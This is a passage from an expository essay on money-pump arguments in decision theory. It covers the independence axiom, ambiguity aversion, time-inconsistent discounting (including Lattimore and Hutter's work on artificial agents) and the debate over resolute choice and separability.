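2. Another tree offers a single choice between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £50. It makes the same two gambles achievable, so by consequentialism she must again choose the 25% chance of £30.
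3. In fact she chooses the 20% chance of £50.

The same reasoning works for any pair of gambles and any mixture, which gives the independence axiom. It also rules out cyclic preferences. Suppose Jay would accept job A from a menu of all three jobs. In a tree where he first either takes B or goes on to choose between A and C, he could not end up with A, because he would choose C over A. This violates consequentialism, since the tree and the menu offer the same three jobs. Similar trees exclude B and C, so Jay cannot choose any job from the menu without violating consequentialism.

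Hammond shows that the three conditions together require a complete, transitive ranking of gambles that satisfies independence. They still allow some agents that don't maximise expected utility, such as one that maximises the chance of the best outcome and considers the other outcomes only to break ties. Expected utility follows if we also require that small changes in probability never abruptly make an acceptable move unacceptable.

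If the woman is sophisticated, she violates consequentialism, because she takes the exit in the common-ratio tree but would take the 20% chance of £50 in a single choice among all three gambles. If she is resolute, she picks the same gamble in both cases, but she violates consistency in subtrees, because she gambles after the draw even though she would take the £30 if she faced that choice on its own.

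Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, points out that arguments of this type also assume the agent treats a 25% chance of an 80% chance of winning as a 20% chance of winning. Someone who doesn't combine probabilities this way could violate independence and still carry out her plans. Experiments suggest that people often fail to combine them, though Etchart-Vincent notes that dropping the assumption makes calculations with decision trees awkward.

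Consequentialism is the condition most open to dispute. Hammond calls consistency in subtrees almost tautological, because an agent who reaches a choice point faces only the part of the tree that remains. He concedes that consequentialism becomes a tautology too if a consequence can include anything. He answers that people should argue about which consequences matter. For example, if it matters that an agent resolved to do something, the description of the outcome should include whether the agent kept that resolution.

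### Risk already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Mark Machina (1989) objected to the idea that a risk stops mattering once it has passed. When the woman in the common-ratio tree gets through the draw, she has just run a 75% risk of getting nothing. Machina argued that an agent whose preferences violate independence regards that risk as consumed but still relevant, just as a diner's choice of dessert may depend on the main course she has already finished.

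Machina therefore derives the woman's later preferences from her original ones by counting the risk she has already borne. After the draw, she still compares a 20% chance of £50 with a 25% chance of £30. She prefers to gamble, as she did at the start, and does so.

Machina's agent acts exactly like the resolute chooser, but for a different reason. The resolute chooser wants the £30 after the draw and overrides that preference. Machina's agent doesn't have that preference, so she is dynamically consistent in the strict sense. Her choice violates separability, however, because it depends on a branch of the tree she can no longer reach.

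Hammond could include the risk an agent has already run in the description of the outcome. Then £30 after a narrow escape would differ from £30 with no risk beforehand. The choice after the draw would no longer match the choice offered on its own, so his proof would not apply to the agent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a rational agent may care about having run a risk.

### When the odds are unknown

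In all these examples, the agent knows the probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg found a similar pattern in 1961 for cases where she doesn't. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are green or black in an unknown proportion. Someone may prefer a bet on red to a bet on green, but prefer a bet on "green or black" to a bet on "red or black". If she were acting on probabilities, the first preference would mean she thought red was more likely than green, and the second would mean she thought the opposite. She seems to want to avoid unknown odds, an attitude called ambiguity aversion.

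Suppose she will learn whether the ball is black before she chooses a bet. If it is not black, both problems become a choice between red and green. As with Allais, if she ignores what she would have won on black, she must choose the same way in both. Choosing red goes against her preference for "green or black", and choosing green goes against her preference for red.

Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, objects that calling a preference reversal dynamically inconsistent assumes the agent expected exactly the news she received. For example, an investor in a drug company that is running trials might think the company could either announce whether the results are bad or say nothing. She would then plan for both possibilities. She could prefer one of two bets after the announcement and the other after silence, and her original preference would still agree with one of these later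 preferences. Hill therefore argues that dynamic consistency should be judged by the contingencies an agent actually plans for.

Hill also proves that an agent who is consistent in this sense, and who expects exactly the news in the theorist's tree, cannot have the beliefs that produce Ellsberg's pattern. On his view, the pattern may show only that she has a different tree in mind. That defence is weaker against a money pump, where the agent knows every offer and every piece of news in advance. If she keeps Ellsberg's preferences after studying the tree, Hill's result implies that she is inconsistent.

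### From ambiguity aversion to a reversal

Elga and Gustafsson's *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (January 2026) gives a proof covering a much wider range of agents. The proof first shows that ambiguity aversion leads to an anticipated reversal, in which the agent prefers one option but knows that she will no longer prefer it whichever way a question turns out. It then shows that any anticipated reversal makes a money pump possible.

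For example, a fair coin is tossed and a ball is drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion. A ticket on any of the four outcomes pays $100 if that outcome occurs. An ambiguity-averse woman prefers a ticket on heads to one on red, and a ticket on tails to one on black. She will learn only whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black.

| Ticket | Match: heads, red | Match: tails, black | Mismatch: heads, black | Mismatch: tails, red |
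|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Tails | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

1. If she learns that they match, the heads and red tickets pay the same in every remaining case, so she is indifferent between them. The same goes for tails and black.
2. If she learns that they do not match, the heads ticket pays the same as the black one, and the tails ticket the same as the red one. She must therefore like red at least as much as heads, or black at least as much as tails.
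3. Suppose she likes red at least as much as heads after a mismatch. Then her original preference for heads over red disappears whatever she learns.
4. Otherwise she likes black at least as much as tails after a mismatch, and her original preference for tails over black disappears in the same way.

A preference that weakens to indifference counts as a reversal here, because a small charge can then decide the choice. The proof also works for people who seek ambiguity if the coin and the urn are swapped.

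### Two trees that take the money

Suppose the woman's preference between heads and red reverses after the news, and that before the news she would pay more than $2 to have heads instead of red. One decision tree exploits her if she is sophisticated. She starts with a heads ticket with a $1 charge, due whether she wins or loses.

- At the first choice point, she can pay another $1 to keep this ticket for good, and the offers end.
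- If she declines, she learns whether the coin and ball match. She can then keep the ticket with its $1 charge, or swap it for a red ticket with no charge.

Once she has the news, she likes red at least as much as heads, so the $1 charge makes her swap. She foresees at the start that if she declines, she will end up with the red ticket. She prefers the heads ticket with $2 of charges to that, so she pays the extra $1. If she had declined every offer, she would have had the same ticket for $1 less.

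Like the upfront pump, this tree ends as soon as she makes the move that backward induction prescribes. Elga and Gustafsson can therefore use the same kind of proof by contradiction, without assuming anything about how she would behave after a mistake.

Naive and myopic choosers need a different tree. The woman now starts with a red ticket and a $1 bonus.

- At the first choice point, she can keep both for good, or swap them for a heads ticket with a $1 charge.
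- If she swaps, she learns whether the coin and ball match. She can then keep the heads ticket, or swap it for a red ticket with no bonus.

A naive chooser thinks the best plan is to get the heads ticket and keep it. A myopic chooser prefers the heads ticket, even with the charge, to the red ticket and the bonus. Both swap for the heads ticket, then swap back after the news, and end up with the red ticket they started with but without the bonus.

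Each tree works only on the choosers it is designed for.

| Chooser | Tree with a fee before the news | Tree with a swap before the news |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Pays, ends with heads and $2 of charges | Keeps red and the $1 bonus |
| Naive or myopic | Declines the fee, ends with red and no charge | Ends with red and no bonus |
| Resolute | Keeps heads with the $1 charge | Ends with heads and the $1 charge, as planned |

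In the tree with a swap, a sophisticated woman foresees that taking the heads ticket will lead to a red ticket without the bonus, so she keeps what she has. In the tree with a fee, a naive or myopic woman sees no reason to pay for a ticket she already holds, and after the news she swaps it for the red one. She ends up with the result she ranked lowest at the start, but she has not paid for anything she could have kept for free.

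The second part of the proof doesn't use ambiguity, so the tree with a fee can also make the woman with common-ratio preferences lose money. She starts with a 20% chance of £50 and a charge of a few pence. She can pay a few pence more to keep that gamble for good. Otherwise she waits for a draw that gives her a 25% chance of going on, and may then swap to the branch that pays £30 if she gets through. If she gets through, she will swap because she prefers the sure £30. If she doesn't, she will swap only to avoid the charge. Waiting therefore amounts to a 25% chance of £30, which she likes less than her present gamble, so she pays. She loses money here because of the same sophistication that protected her in Hey and Lotito's tree.

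### What the proof assumes

The first part assumes that the woman's preferences are complete and transitive both before and after the news, that she keeps the same preferences over final outcomes, and that she knows all this and which decision tree she is in. It also relies on a principle that Elga and Gustafsson call Learning Elimination. Under this principle, once she has learned something, her preference between options depends only on their outcomes in the cases still possible. In their example, a lottery on the numbers 1 to 500, someone who learns that the winning number is 5 or 18 has no reason to care what her ticket would have paid if the number were 200.

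Both trees rely on the same assumption about small fees as the pumps for cyclic preferences, and the tree for naive and myopic choosers also relies on a matching assumption about small bonuses. The tree for sophisticated choosers also relies on the chooser having the same limited trust in their own rationality as in the upfront pump.

These assumptions are weaker than those of earlier proofs. In 1988 Teddy Seidenfeld showed that some ambiguity-averse agents are exploitable, but his proof used a stronger form of backward induction and gambles with externally fixed probabilities. Elga and Gustafsson also don't assume Savage's sure-thing principle, which many defenders of ambiguity aversion reject.

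Someone who uses ambiguity only to break exact ties escapes the money pump, because she would not pay a penny to avoid ambiguity. Elga and Gustafsson do not count her as ambiguity-sensitive, since she can behave just like someone who maximises expected utility. The proof also does not cover agents with incomplete preferences, though *Money-Pump Arguments* has separate pumps for them.

### Dominated choices, unwanted news and sunk costs

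Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argued against the view that Ellsberg's preferences are rational. They showed that a naive ambiguity-averse agent can end up with a dominated option, but, as Elga and Gustafsson report, they held that sophisticated choice "escapes the paradox of choosing dominated acts". The tree with a fee is a counterexample, because the sophisticated woman ends up with $2 of charges on a ticket she could have had with $1 of charges.

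Al-Najjar and Weinstein could reply that she could not have ended up with it, since she knew she would swap it after the news. The only other result she could count on was the red ticket, which does not dominate the one she chose. The same dispute arose over whether a sophisticated Jay could have kept job A. But even if this reply is right, she still pays to avoid free information, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves list aversion to information among the absurd effects of ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi answers in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such effects are less absurd than they look, because they reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when the odds are unknown.

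Machina's idea suggests another way out. If the woman still cares about what her ticket would have paid in cases she has now ruled out, she violates Learning Elimination and need not reverse. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, an earlier draft of their article, describe what this would commit her to. In their example, applied here to Ellsberg's urn, a bettor who doesn't yet know whether the ball is black can spend a fixed sum to receive the prize if it is. If it turns out not to be black, she bets on red or green. To follow her original preferences, she must bet on green if she spent the money, because she preferred "green or black", and on red if she didn't, because she preferred red to green. She faces the same two bets either way, so keeping to her plans means choosing between them according to whether she spent money she can no longer recover.

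Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this as irrational as any other concern with sunk costs. They suggest that Ellsberg preferences come from a habit that is sensible elsewhere. A person who offers a bet on an unknown urn may have rigged it, so refusing is often wise, and people carry that caution into experiments where nobody can alter the odds.

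## Discounting and preference reversals over time

A preference can also reverse without new information, as it does for the worker who puts off her retirement savings whenever a contribution is due. Whether an agent's preferences reverse in this way depends on how it weighs benefits that come at different times.

### Three discount functions

A discount function gives the weight that an agent puts on a unit of utility it will receive after a delay of t periods. The agent multiplies each future utility by its weight, adds up the results and prefers the option with the larger total. Economists mostly use three such functions:

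- **Exponential:** the weight is δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. Each extra period of delay removes the same proportion.
- **Hyperbolic:** the weight is 1/(1 + κt), where a larger κ means less patience.
- **Quasi-hyperbolic:** the weight is 1 for the present and βδ^t for every later period, with β below 1. If β were 1, this would be the exponential function.

The table gives some weights, with a day as the period.

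| Discount function | Now | 1 day | 10 days | 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 1/2, δ = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose an agent can have 10 units of utility on day 10 or 15 units on day 11. It prefers the 15 units if it gives day 11 more than two thirds of the weight it gives day 10. On day 0, all three agents in the table prefer the 15 units. On day 10, the exponential agent still does, because it always gives each day 90% of the weight of the day before. The other two now give day 11 half the weight of day 10, so they prefer the 10 units.

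A constant discount rate cannot produce such a reversal. Let x be a reward on day s and y a reward on a later day t. On any day n up to day s, an exponential agent with daily discount factor δ values them at δ^(s−n)x and δ^(t−n)y. The ratio of these values is x/(δ^(t−s)y), which does not depend on n, so the agent prefers the same reward on day s as on day 0.

### Strotz's result

Strotz proved the converse, that only a constant discount rate rules out reversals in general. His result assumes that the consumer values a plan by adding up the utility of each moment, weighted by a discount function that depends only on how far away the moment is and is the same on every date. It also assumes that the utility of a moment doesn't depend on which day is the present, and that the limits on consumption don't either, apart from what the consumer has already used up. Finally, the consumer is assumed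 to foresee everything and to be free to reconsider the plan at any time.

These conditions allow certain dates to matter in themselves. In Strotz's example, a man may give extra weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because the date is close or because it is his birthday. The birthday matters as much to him in March as in September, so only the weight he gives to closeness can make him revise a plan.

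If time is divided into whole periods, everything left in a plan moves one period nearer each time a period passes. To rule out revisions to the plan, the discount weights on all the remaining outcomes must change in the same proportion. Each period's weight must therefore be a constant fraction of the previous period's, which is exponential discounting.

The result concerns the shape of the discount function, not its steepness. Callender (2021) points out in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that an exponential discounter may care very little about the future and carry out a ruinous plan without wavering.

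### A pump that needs only the passing of time

Suppose the quasi-hyperbolic agent from the table, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, is initially due to receive the 10 units on day 10. On day 0, an exploiter offers to exchange them for 15 units on day 11, for an immediate fee of 1 unit. On day 10, he will offer to reverse the exchange for another 1 unit.

On day 0, the 15 units are worth 7.5 to her and the 10 are worth 5. If she is naive, she expects to keep the 15, so she accepts the exchange, which gives her 7.5 − 1 = 6.5. On day 10, the 10 units are immediate and count in full, while the 15 are still worth 7.5. Exchanging back gives her 10 − 1 = 9, so she accepts again. She has paid 2 units and ends up with the reward she started with. The exploiter could have charged almost 2.5 units each time. A myopic agent would make the same two exchanges.

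A sophisticated agent foresees on day 0 that she would exchange back. If she accepted the first offer, she would end up with 10 units on day 10 minus the second fee, which is worth 4.5 now. Subtracting the first fee leaves 3.5. Refusing is worth 5, so she refuses and pays nothing. A resolute agent pays for the first exchange and turns down the second, although by then she would rather have the 10. She has paid 1 unit, but she gets a larger reward than the one she started with.

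### Paying for commitment

The sophisticated agent escapes the pump but still doesn't get the 15 units, which on day 0 she would like to have. Suppose a bank offers her the 15 units on day 11, with no option to exchange them back. On day 0 this commitment raises the value of her prospects from 5 to 7.5, so she will pay up to 2.5 units for it. This is an ordinary purchase, because she gets something she could not otherwise count on getting.

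The case is different if she already has the 15 units. Suppose the exploiter plans to offer her 10 units for them on day 10, with no fee, and on day 0 he asks for 1 unit to drop this plan. She knows she would accept the offer, which would leave her with a reward worth 5 now. Paying him leaves her with 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, so she pays. She ends up with what she started with, less 1 unit, and she would have kept all of it had she refused both to pay and to trade. This is the upfront pump again, with a preference that changes over time instead of a cyclic one, and the dispute over whether Jay could have kept job A applies here too.

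So paying for commitment is sensible in both cases, given what she will do on day 10, but in the second case she also loses money to a money pump. Neither someone who discounted at a constant rate nor a resolute agent would pay the exploiter anything.

Strotz saw nothing irrational in buying commitment. He expected people to regret it later, since a commitment they never wanted to escape would have had no purpose. He asked instead why people do not commit themselves more often, and answered that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will also pay to keep their options open. These reasons not to commit do not arise in a money pump, where the agent knows every offer in advance.

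As in the drug example, whether the agent has lost anything depends on the day from which one judges. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) judge from what they call the long-run perspective, that of an imagined earlier period in which the agent has nothing to decide and gives all later periods equal weight. By that standard, the naive agent in the first pump ends up with 8 units when she could have had 10 by refusing both offers. The agent who pays the exploiter 1 unit to withdraw his offer ends up with 14 instead of 10. Strotz similarly would trust a man to divide his resources among future dates as long as none of those dates was close.

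### Two tasks that tell four choosers apart

Only a sophisticated agent pays the exploiter to withdraw his offer, so payment is good evidence that the agent is sophisticated, provided it has no other reason to pay. Refusal doesn't distinguish between naive, resolute and time-consistent agents, because all three would refuse. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe two tasks that reveal more about how an agent chooses, though they did not design the tasks for this purpose.

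A person usually goes to the cinema on Saturdays. Over the next four weeks the cinema is showing a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and one with Johnny Depp, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units to her. In the first task, she must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it. In the second task, she has a coupon for one film and cannot afford any others. Again β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so on any Saturday she gives that day's film its full value and later films half of theirs.

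O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate the results for a time-consistent person (β = 1) and for naive and sophisticated people with β = 1/2. The last row adds a resolute person with the same preferences who makes her plan in week 1.

| Chooser | Week she writes the report | Week she uses the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 1 | 4 |
| Naive | 4 | 3 |
| Sophisticated | 2 | 1 |
| Resolute | 2 | 4 |

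The time-consistent person misses the worst film in the first task and sees the best one in the second.

The naive person puts the report off in week 1 because she would rather miss next week's good film, which she now values at 2.5, than today's, which she values at 3. She puts it off again in week 2, when she values the current film at 5 and the next at 4, and in week 3, when the values are 8 and 6.5. She then misses the film she most wanted to see. With the coupon, she waits for the Depp film until week 3, when she values the great film at 8 and the Depp film at 6.5, so she sees the great film instead.

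The sophisticated person works backwards. She knows that in week 3 she would put the report off until week 4. In week 2 she would therefore face a cost of 5 at once or 13 later, which counts as 6.5, so she would write it then. She can therefore safely see the mediocre film in week 1. The same foresight hurts her with the coupon. She knows she would see the great film in week 3, so in week 2 she would choose between 5 now and 8 later, which counts as 4, and take the good film. In week 1 her choice is therefore between 3 now and 5 later, which counts as 2.5, so she uses the coupon on the mediocre film.

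In week 1, the resolute person values the four films at 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5. She plans to miss the week 2 film, which she values least, and to see the week 4 film, which she values most, and she does both.

Both tasks are needed to tell the four types apart. Someone who writes the report in week 2 may be sophisticated or resolute, and someone who saves the coupon until week 4 may be resolute or time-consistent, but each type gives a different pair of answers. A myopic chooser, who treats not using the coupon today as never using it, would use it in week 1, as the sophisticated person does. When she would write the report depends on what she thinks would happen if she never wrote it.

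The test works only for some degrees of present bias. With these four values, the table holds if β is between 5/13 and 3/5, or roughly 0.38 and 0.6. If β is above 8/13, about 0.62, everyone writes the report in week 1 and saves the coupon until week 4, so the test does not detect a mild present bias. A tester therefore needs some idea of β before choosing the values, or has to try several sets.

Tasks in which the agent acts once or not at all also reveal more than choices about how much to consume. Selden and Wei cite Robert Pollak's 1968 result that if a consumer's utility in each period is the logarithm of her consumption, her naive and sophisticated plans always agree, however she discounts. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* goes further by pairing non-exponential discounting models with time-consistent ones that predict the same behaviour.

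### When foresight makes things worse

By the long-run standard, the naive person loses 10 units on the report and 5 on the coupon, compared with the time-consistent person. The sophisticated person loses 2 on the report and 10 on the coupon. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that this pattern is general. When the costs of a task are immediate, even a tiny present bias can hurt a naive person badly, because she may put the task off many times and each delay adds a small loss. A sophisticated person decides to delay only once, since she knows when she will act. When the rewards are immediate, a tiny bias can badly hurt only the sophisticated person. She expects to give in near the end, so she gives in a little earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step until she gives in at the start.

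Foresight can also make present bias hard to detect. In another of their examples, someone must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday and miss that day's sport on television. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it on either of the other days. The sport is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. A time-consistent person writes the paper on Saturday. A sophisticated person with β = 1/2 knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday, which an observer might mistake for unusual self-control.

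Some choices, however, prove inconsistency even if nobody sells commitments or makes exploitative offers. Suppose a person must do a task once, in one of three periods. If she acts in period 1, she loses 1 unit and gains nothing. If she acts in period 2, she gains 5 immediately and loses 8 later. If she acts in period 3, she gains 1 and loses nothing. Acting in period 3 is better than acting in period 1, yet a sophisticated person with β = 1/2 acts in period 1 because she knows she would otherwise act in period 2 for the immediate 5. O'Donoghue and Rabin have a matching case for the naive person, who passes up a free unit in period 1 because she plans to do something better but unpleasant in period 2. In period 2 she avoids it, and in period 3 she loses a unit and gains nothing. No time-consistent person would make either choice, whatever her discount rate.

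### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

So far the present-biased agent has had the same bias every day. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates this assumption from two others that are easy to confuse with it. Three questions about the earlier rewards bring out the differences:

1. On day 0, would you rather have 10 units now or 15 tomorrow?
2. On day 0, would you rather have 10 units on day 10 or 15 on day 11?
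3. On day 10, would you rather have 10 units now or 15 tomorrow?

An agent's preferences are stationary if delaying both rewards by the same amount of time doesn't change which she prefers, so that her answers to questions 1 and 2 match. They are time-invariant if they depend on how far away the rewards are and not on the date when she is asked, so that her answers to 1 and 3 match. They are time-consistent if her preference between rewards on fixed dates stays the same as the dates approach, so that her answers to 2 and 3 match. If any two of these matches hold, so does the third, and the same is true of the properties as Halevy defines them, for all amounts and dates.

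The agent with β = 1/2 takes the 10, the 15 and the 10. Her preferences are time-invariant but neither stationary nor time-consistent. Another agent might take the 10, the 15 and the 15, because she is impatient on day 0 but patient by day 10. She makes the same choices as the first agent on day 0, but she is time-consistent, and she loses nothing to the discounting pump beyond a fair price for the larger reward.

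Callender stresses that an agent who answers questions 1 and 2 differently has both preferences at the same time, so she has not changed her mind. He adds that most experiments on time preference ask only questions of that type. In Halevy's experiments, about half of the people with time-inconsistent choices had stationary preferences. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in which a person's preferences about wine on day 10 violate stationarity, although she never disagrees with her future self about whether to have the wine that day. Callender's example is someone who wants variety in her meals. She may prefer the series fish-vegetables-fish to vegetables-fish-vegetables, but reverse that preference if each series has to begin with an extra meal of fish.

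The discounting pump counts against time inconsistency, but an argument for a constant discount rate must also assume time invariance, as Strotz did when he gave his consumer the same discount function on every date. Callender looks for a justification in Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls's view that mere position in time gives no reason to care more or less about something. This view, together with the threat of exploitation, is the best case he can find for exponential discounting. He does not accept it, and thinks other forms of discounting are often rational. For example, a person whose income falls unexpectedly may sensibly become less patient than she was a month ago.

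### Discounting in artificial agents

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its discount function, whereas a tester has to infer a language model's time preferences from its answers. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) worked out which discount functions keep an agent's plans consistent over time. At each step, their agent acts and then receives a reward between 0 and 1, in an environment that may involve chance. They drop Strotz's condition that the agent uses the same discount function at every step and give it a separate list of weights for each step, where d(k, t) is the weight the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t.

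Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if its weights at each later step are a rescaled version of its original ones. In symbols, for every k there is a number α(k) such that d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for all t from k onwards. The "if" direction holds because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which plan is best. For the "only if" direction, suppose the ratio between the weights of two future rewards changes at some step. Someone could then choose the sizes of the rewards so that the agent first prefers one and later the other.

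Strotz's result follows from two equations. If the weights depend only on distance, then d(2, t+1) = d(1, t). Consistency requires d(2, t+1) = α(2) × d(1, t+1). Together, these equations imply that each weight in the original list is the one before it divided by α(2), so the discounting is exponential.

Without Strotz's condition, some other discount functions are also time-consistent. An agent with a fixed lifetime gives equal weight to every reward up to a set date and none to later ones. It is not time-invariant, because it looks less far ahead as that date approaches, but it is time-consistent, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime for this reason. An agent with a constant horizon, which always looks the same number of steps ahead, is time-inconsistent.

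Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent with a constant horizon can keep waiting for a larger reward and never collect one. Their agent cares only about the current step and the next one. At each step it can collect a reward or wait, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. At step 1 it prefers to wait and collect 2/3 at step 2. But at step 2 it prefers to wait for 3/4, and the same reversal happens at every later step. An exponential discounter would eventually collect, because the reward comes to grow too slowly to make up for the delay. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead also have a constant horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes them serious problems, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

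The agent that waits forever is naive. To make it sophisticated, Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, who chooses the best action given what the later players will do. They prove that the players always have at least one stable plan, from which no player would gain by departing alone. This example has two such plans. In one, the agent is disposed to collect at every odd step, so it collects 1/2 at step 1. In the other, it is disposed to collect at every even step, so it waits once and collects 2/3. The agent cannot choose between the plans by predicting its own behaviour, because either prediction is correct if the agent acts on it. The first player can settle which plan is followed by waiting, but Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to give agents consistent discount functions.

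A naive agent whose discounting is slightly inconsistent loses, by its original weights, no more than the total change in its weights from each step to the next, plus a similar term comparing its weights at the first step with those at the last step that matters. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function are therefore harmless, but a small present bias may not be. With β = 0.99 and δ = 1, the weights change by 0.01 at every step, so over 100 steps this bound rises to about 1, which is the largest reward the agent can get in a single step.

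## Whether sticking to a plan is a rational escape

A resolute agent can avoid paying for something it could have kept in all of these pumps. Jay, whose preferences among three jobs form a cycle, can resolve at the start of the upfront pump to decline every offer. He then keeps job A for free, whereas a sophisticated Jay pays $25 for it. If it is rational for Jay to carry out that plan, the $25 loss results from how the sophisticated Jay chooses, and the pump is poor evidence against his preferences.

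The plan's one awkward step is at the last offer, where Jay must keep A even though he could swap it for C, which he prefers. His only reason to keep A is a plan he made while other options were open, and under separability that plan is not a reason. The dispute over resolute choice is therefore largely a dispute over separability.

### What a resolute agent gains

Edward McClennen's case for resolute choice starts from its results, which O'Donoghue and Rabin's cinema coupon example illustrates. The coupon covers one of four weekly films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units in that order. A present-biased person counts later films at half their value. She uses the coupon in week 1 if she is sophisticated and in week 4 if she is resolute. The table shows how much she values each course of action each week, assuming that a film she has already seen no longer counts.

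| Week | Sophisticated: film in week 1 | Resolute: film in week 4 | Using the coupon this week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The resolute plan is worth more to her than the sophisticated one in every week, even week 3, when she would like to give in. In week 1, a sophisticated person would pay up to 3.5 units to a cinema that agreed to accept her coupon only in week 4. A resolute person can stick to her plan without paying for that service.

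McClennen thought of a person as a series of selves, one for each week, and of the plan as a bargain among them. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes his description of resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". The week 3 self gives up 1.5 units by waiting, but without the arrangement she would have had no coupon.

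The philosopher David Gauthier turned this thought into a test for when to keep to a plan. An agent should carry on if doing so now leaves her better off than if she had never adopted the plan. In week 3 waiting is worth 6.5, and without the plan she would have nothing, so she should wait. Jay should also keep to his plan, since A is better than the A− he would have had without one. By the same test, Gauthier concluded that a person should honour an assurance that has brought her a benefit, but should not carry out a threat that has failed, because carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

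Hammond's drug taker is a harder case. Nothing in the example shows that his later self, after taking the drug, would rather stop than never have started. If he wouldn't, the plan benefits only his earlier self, so it isn't cooperation between the two.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* calls psychological feasibility the fundamental problem with McClennen's proposal. In the paper's own model, each self ranks options by considering only the part of the decision tree still ahead, so separability would hold if the selves did not cooperate. The paper also considers the more modest aim, short of full resoluteness, of never paying a fee only to end up back at a decision one has already faced.

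### Acting against a preference

*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six possible meanings of resoluteness and rejects each as a defence against the pumps. On the most literal reading, which Gustafsson calls the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent prefers to depart from the plan but follows it anyway. For example, in week 3 the coupon holder wants, all things considered, to see that day's film but stays at home.

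Gustafsson objects that this is irrational. The description of each outcome is supposed to include everything she cares about, so if waiting had further value to her, her preference would already reflect it. He also thinks Gauthier's test compares the plan with the wrong alternative. In week 1 the alternative was the mediocre film, but in week 3 she has the coupon and the alternative is a film she values at 8. The prospect of doing worse without a plan was a good reason to adopt one, but she can no longer choose that outcome. Rabinowicz takes a similar view. He accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but thinks the rationality of an action is a local matter and does not require resoluteness.

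A defender can reply that this assumes what McClennen denied, that an agent's current preference is the right measure of what to do. This reply needs independent support, and Thoma (2017) offers some in *Advice for the Steady*. She proposes judging choices by an agent's more basic desires instead of by the agent's preferences between options. A preference can misrepresent those desires, particularly under temptation, and then it may be rational to act against it.

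This supports resolute choice but undermines its defenders' argument for it. Thoma argues that their argument fails if preferences are the standard, and that if they are not, it is redundant except in a special case. The coupon holder who resists a misleading temptation is simply doing what serves her desires, and she needs no theory about bargains between selves.

Thoma applies the same reasoning to the money pump. On her account, paying for job A is bad because it frustrates a basic desire, such as the desire for money. But Jay could protect that desire by ignoring or temporarily adjusting one preference at the crucial moment, and keep his cycle the rest of the time. She concludes that the pump gives a reason to drop the cycle only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. Many people presumably do want that, but Gustafsson needs a much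 stronger argument than one that applies only to them.

### Memory and policies chosen in advance

Gustafsson defends separability mainly by appealing to sunk costs. He sees no reason for an option that is no longer available to affect a choice among those that remain. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that he seems to assume that agents have no memory, when an agent could consider the whole decision tree when choosing.

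Separability is less demanding than that. Jay can remember every offer he has had and learn from them, but he can't treat an option he has lost as a reason for or against one he still has. Looking at the full decision tree is not enough either, since he still needs a reason to stick to A when the recruiter offers C.

Agents that choose whole policies pose a more serious challenge. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay critical of Gustafsson's book, argues that "updatelessness" undermines separability. An updateless agent works out the best policy given what it knew at the start, and follows it whatever it later learns. If it started with common-ratio preferences, it would gamble after getting through the draw instead of taking the sure £30, because gambling was part of the best policy before the draw.

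This shows that separability is a substantive assumption about how an agent works, and that one could describe, and perhaps build, an agent for which it is false. It doesn't prove that such an agent is rational, since Gustafsson would object to it just as he objects to the coupon holder who stays at home. Separability is also false of Machina's agent, who goes on caring about the risks she has run.

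### Changing the preference or closing off the choice

On two of Gustafsson's readings, adopting a plan changes the agent in a way that avoids any need to act against a preference. Under the Revision Approach, the agent's preferences change. Once Jay has decided to keep A, he prefers it to everything else on offer, so the recruiter cannot tempt him. Under the Constraint Approach, Jay's preferences stay the same, but he can no longer depart from the plan.

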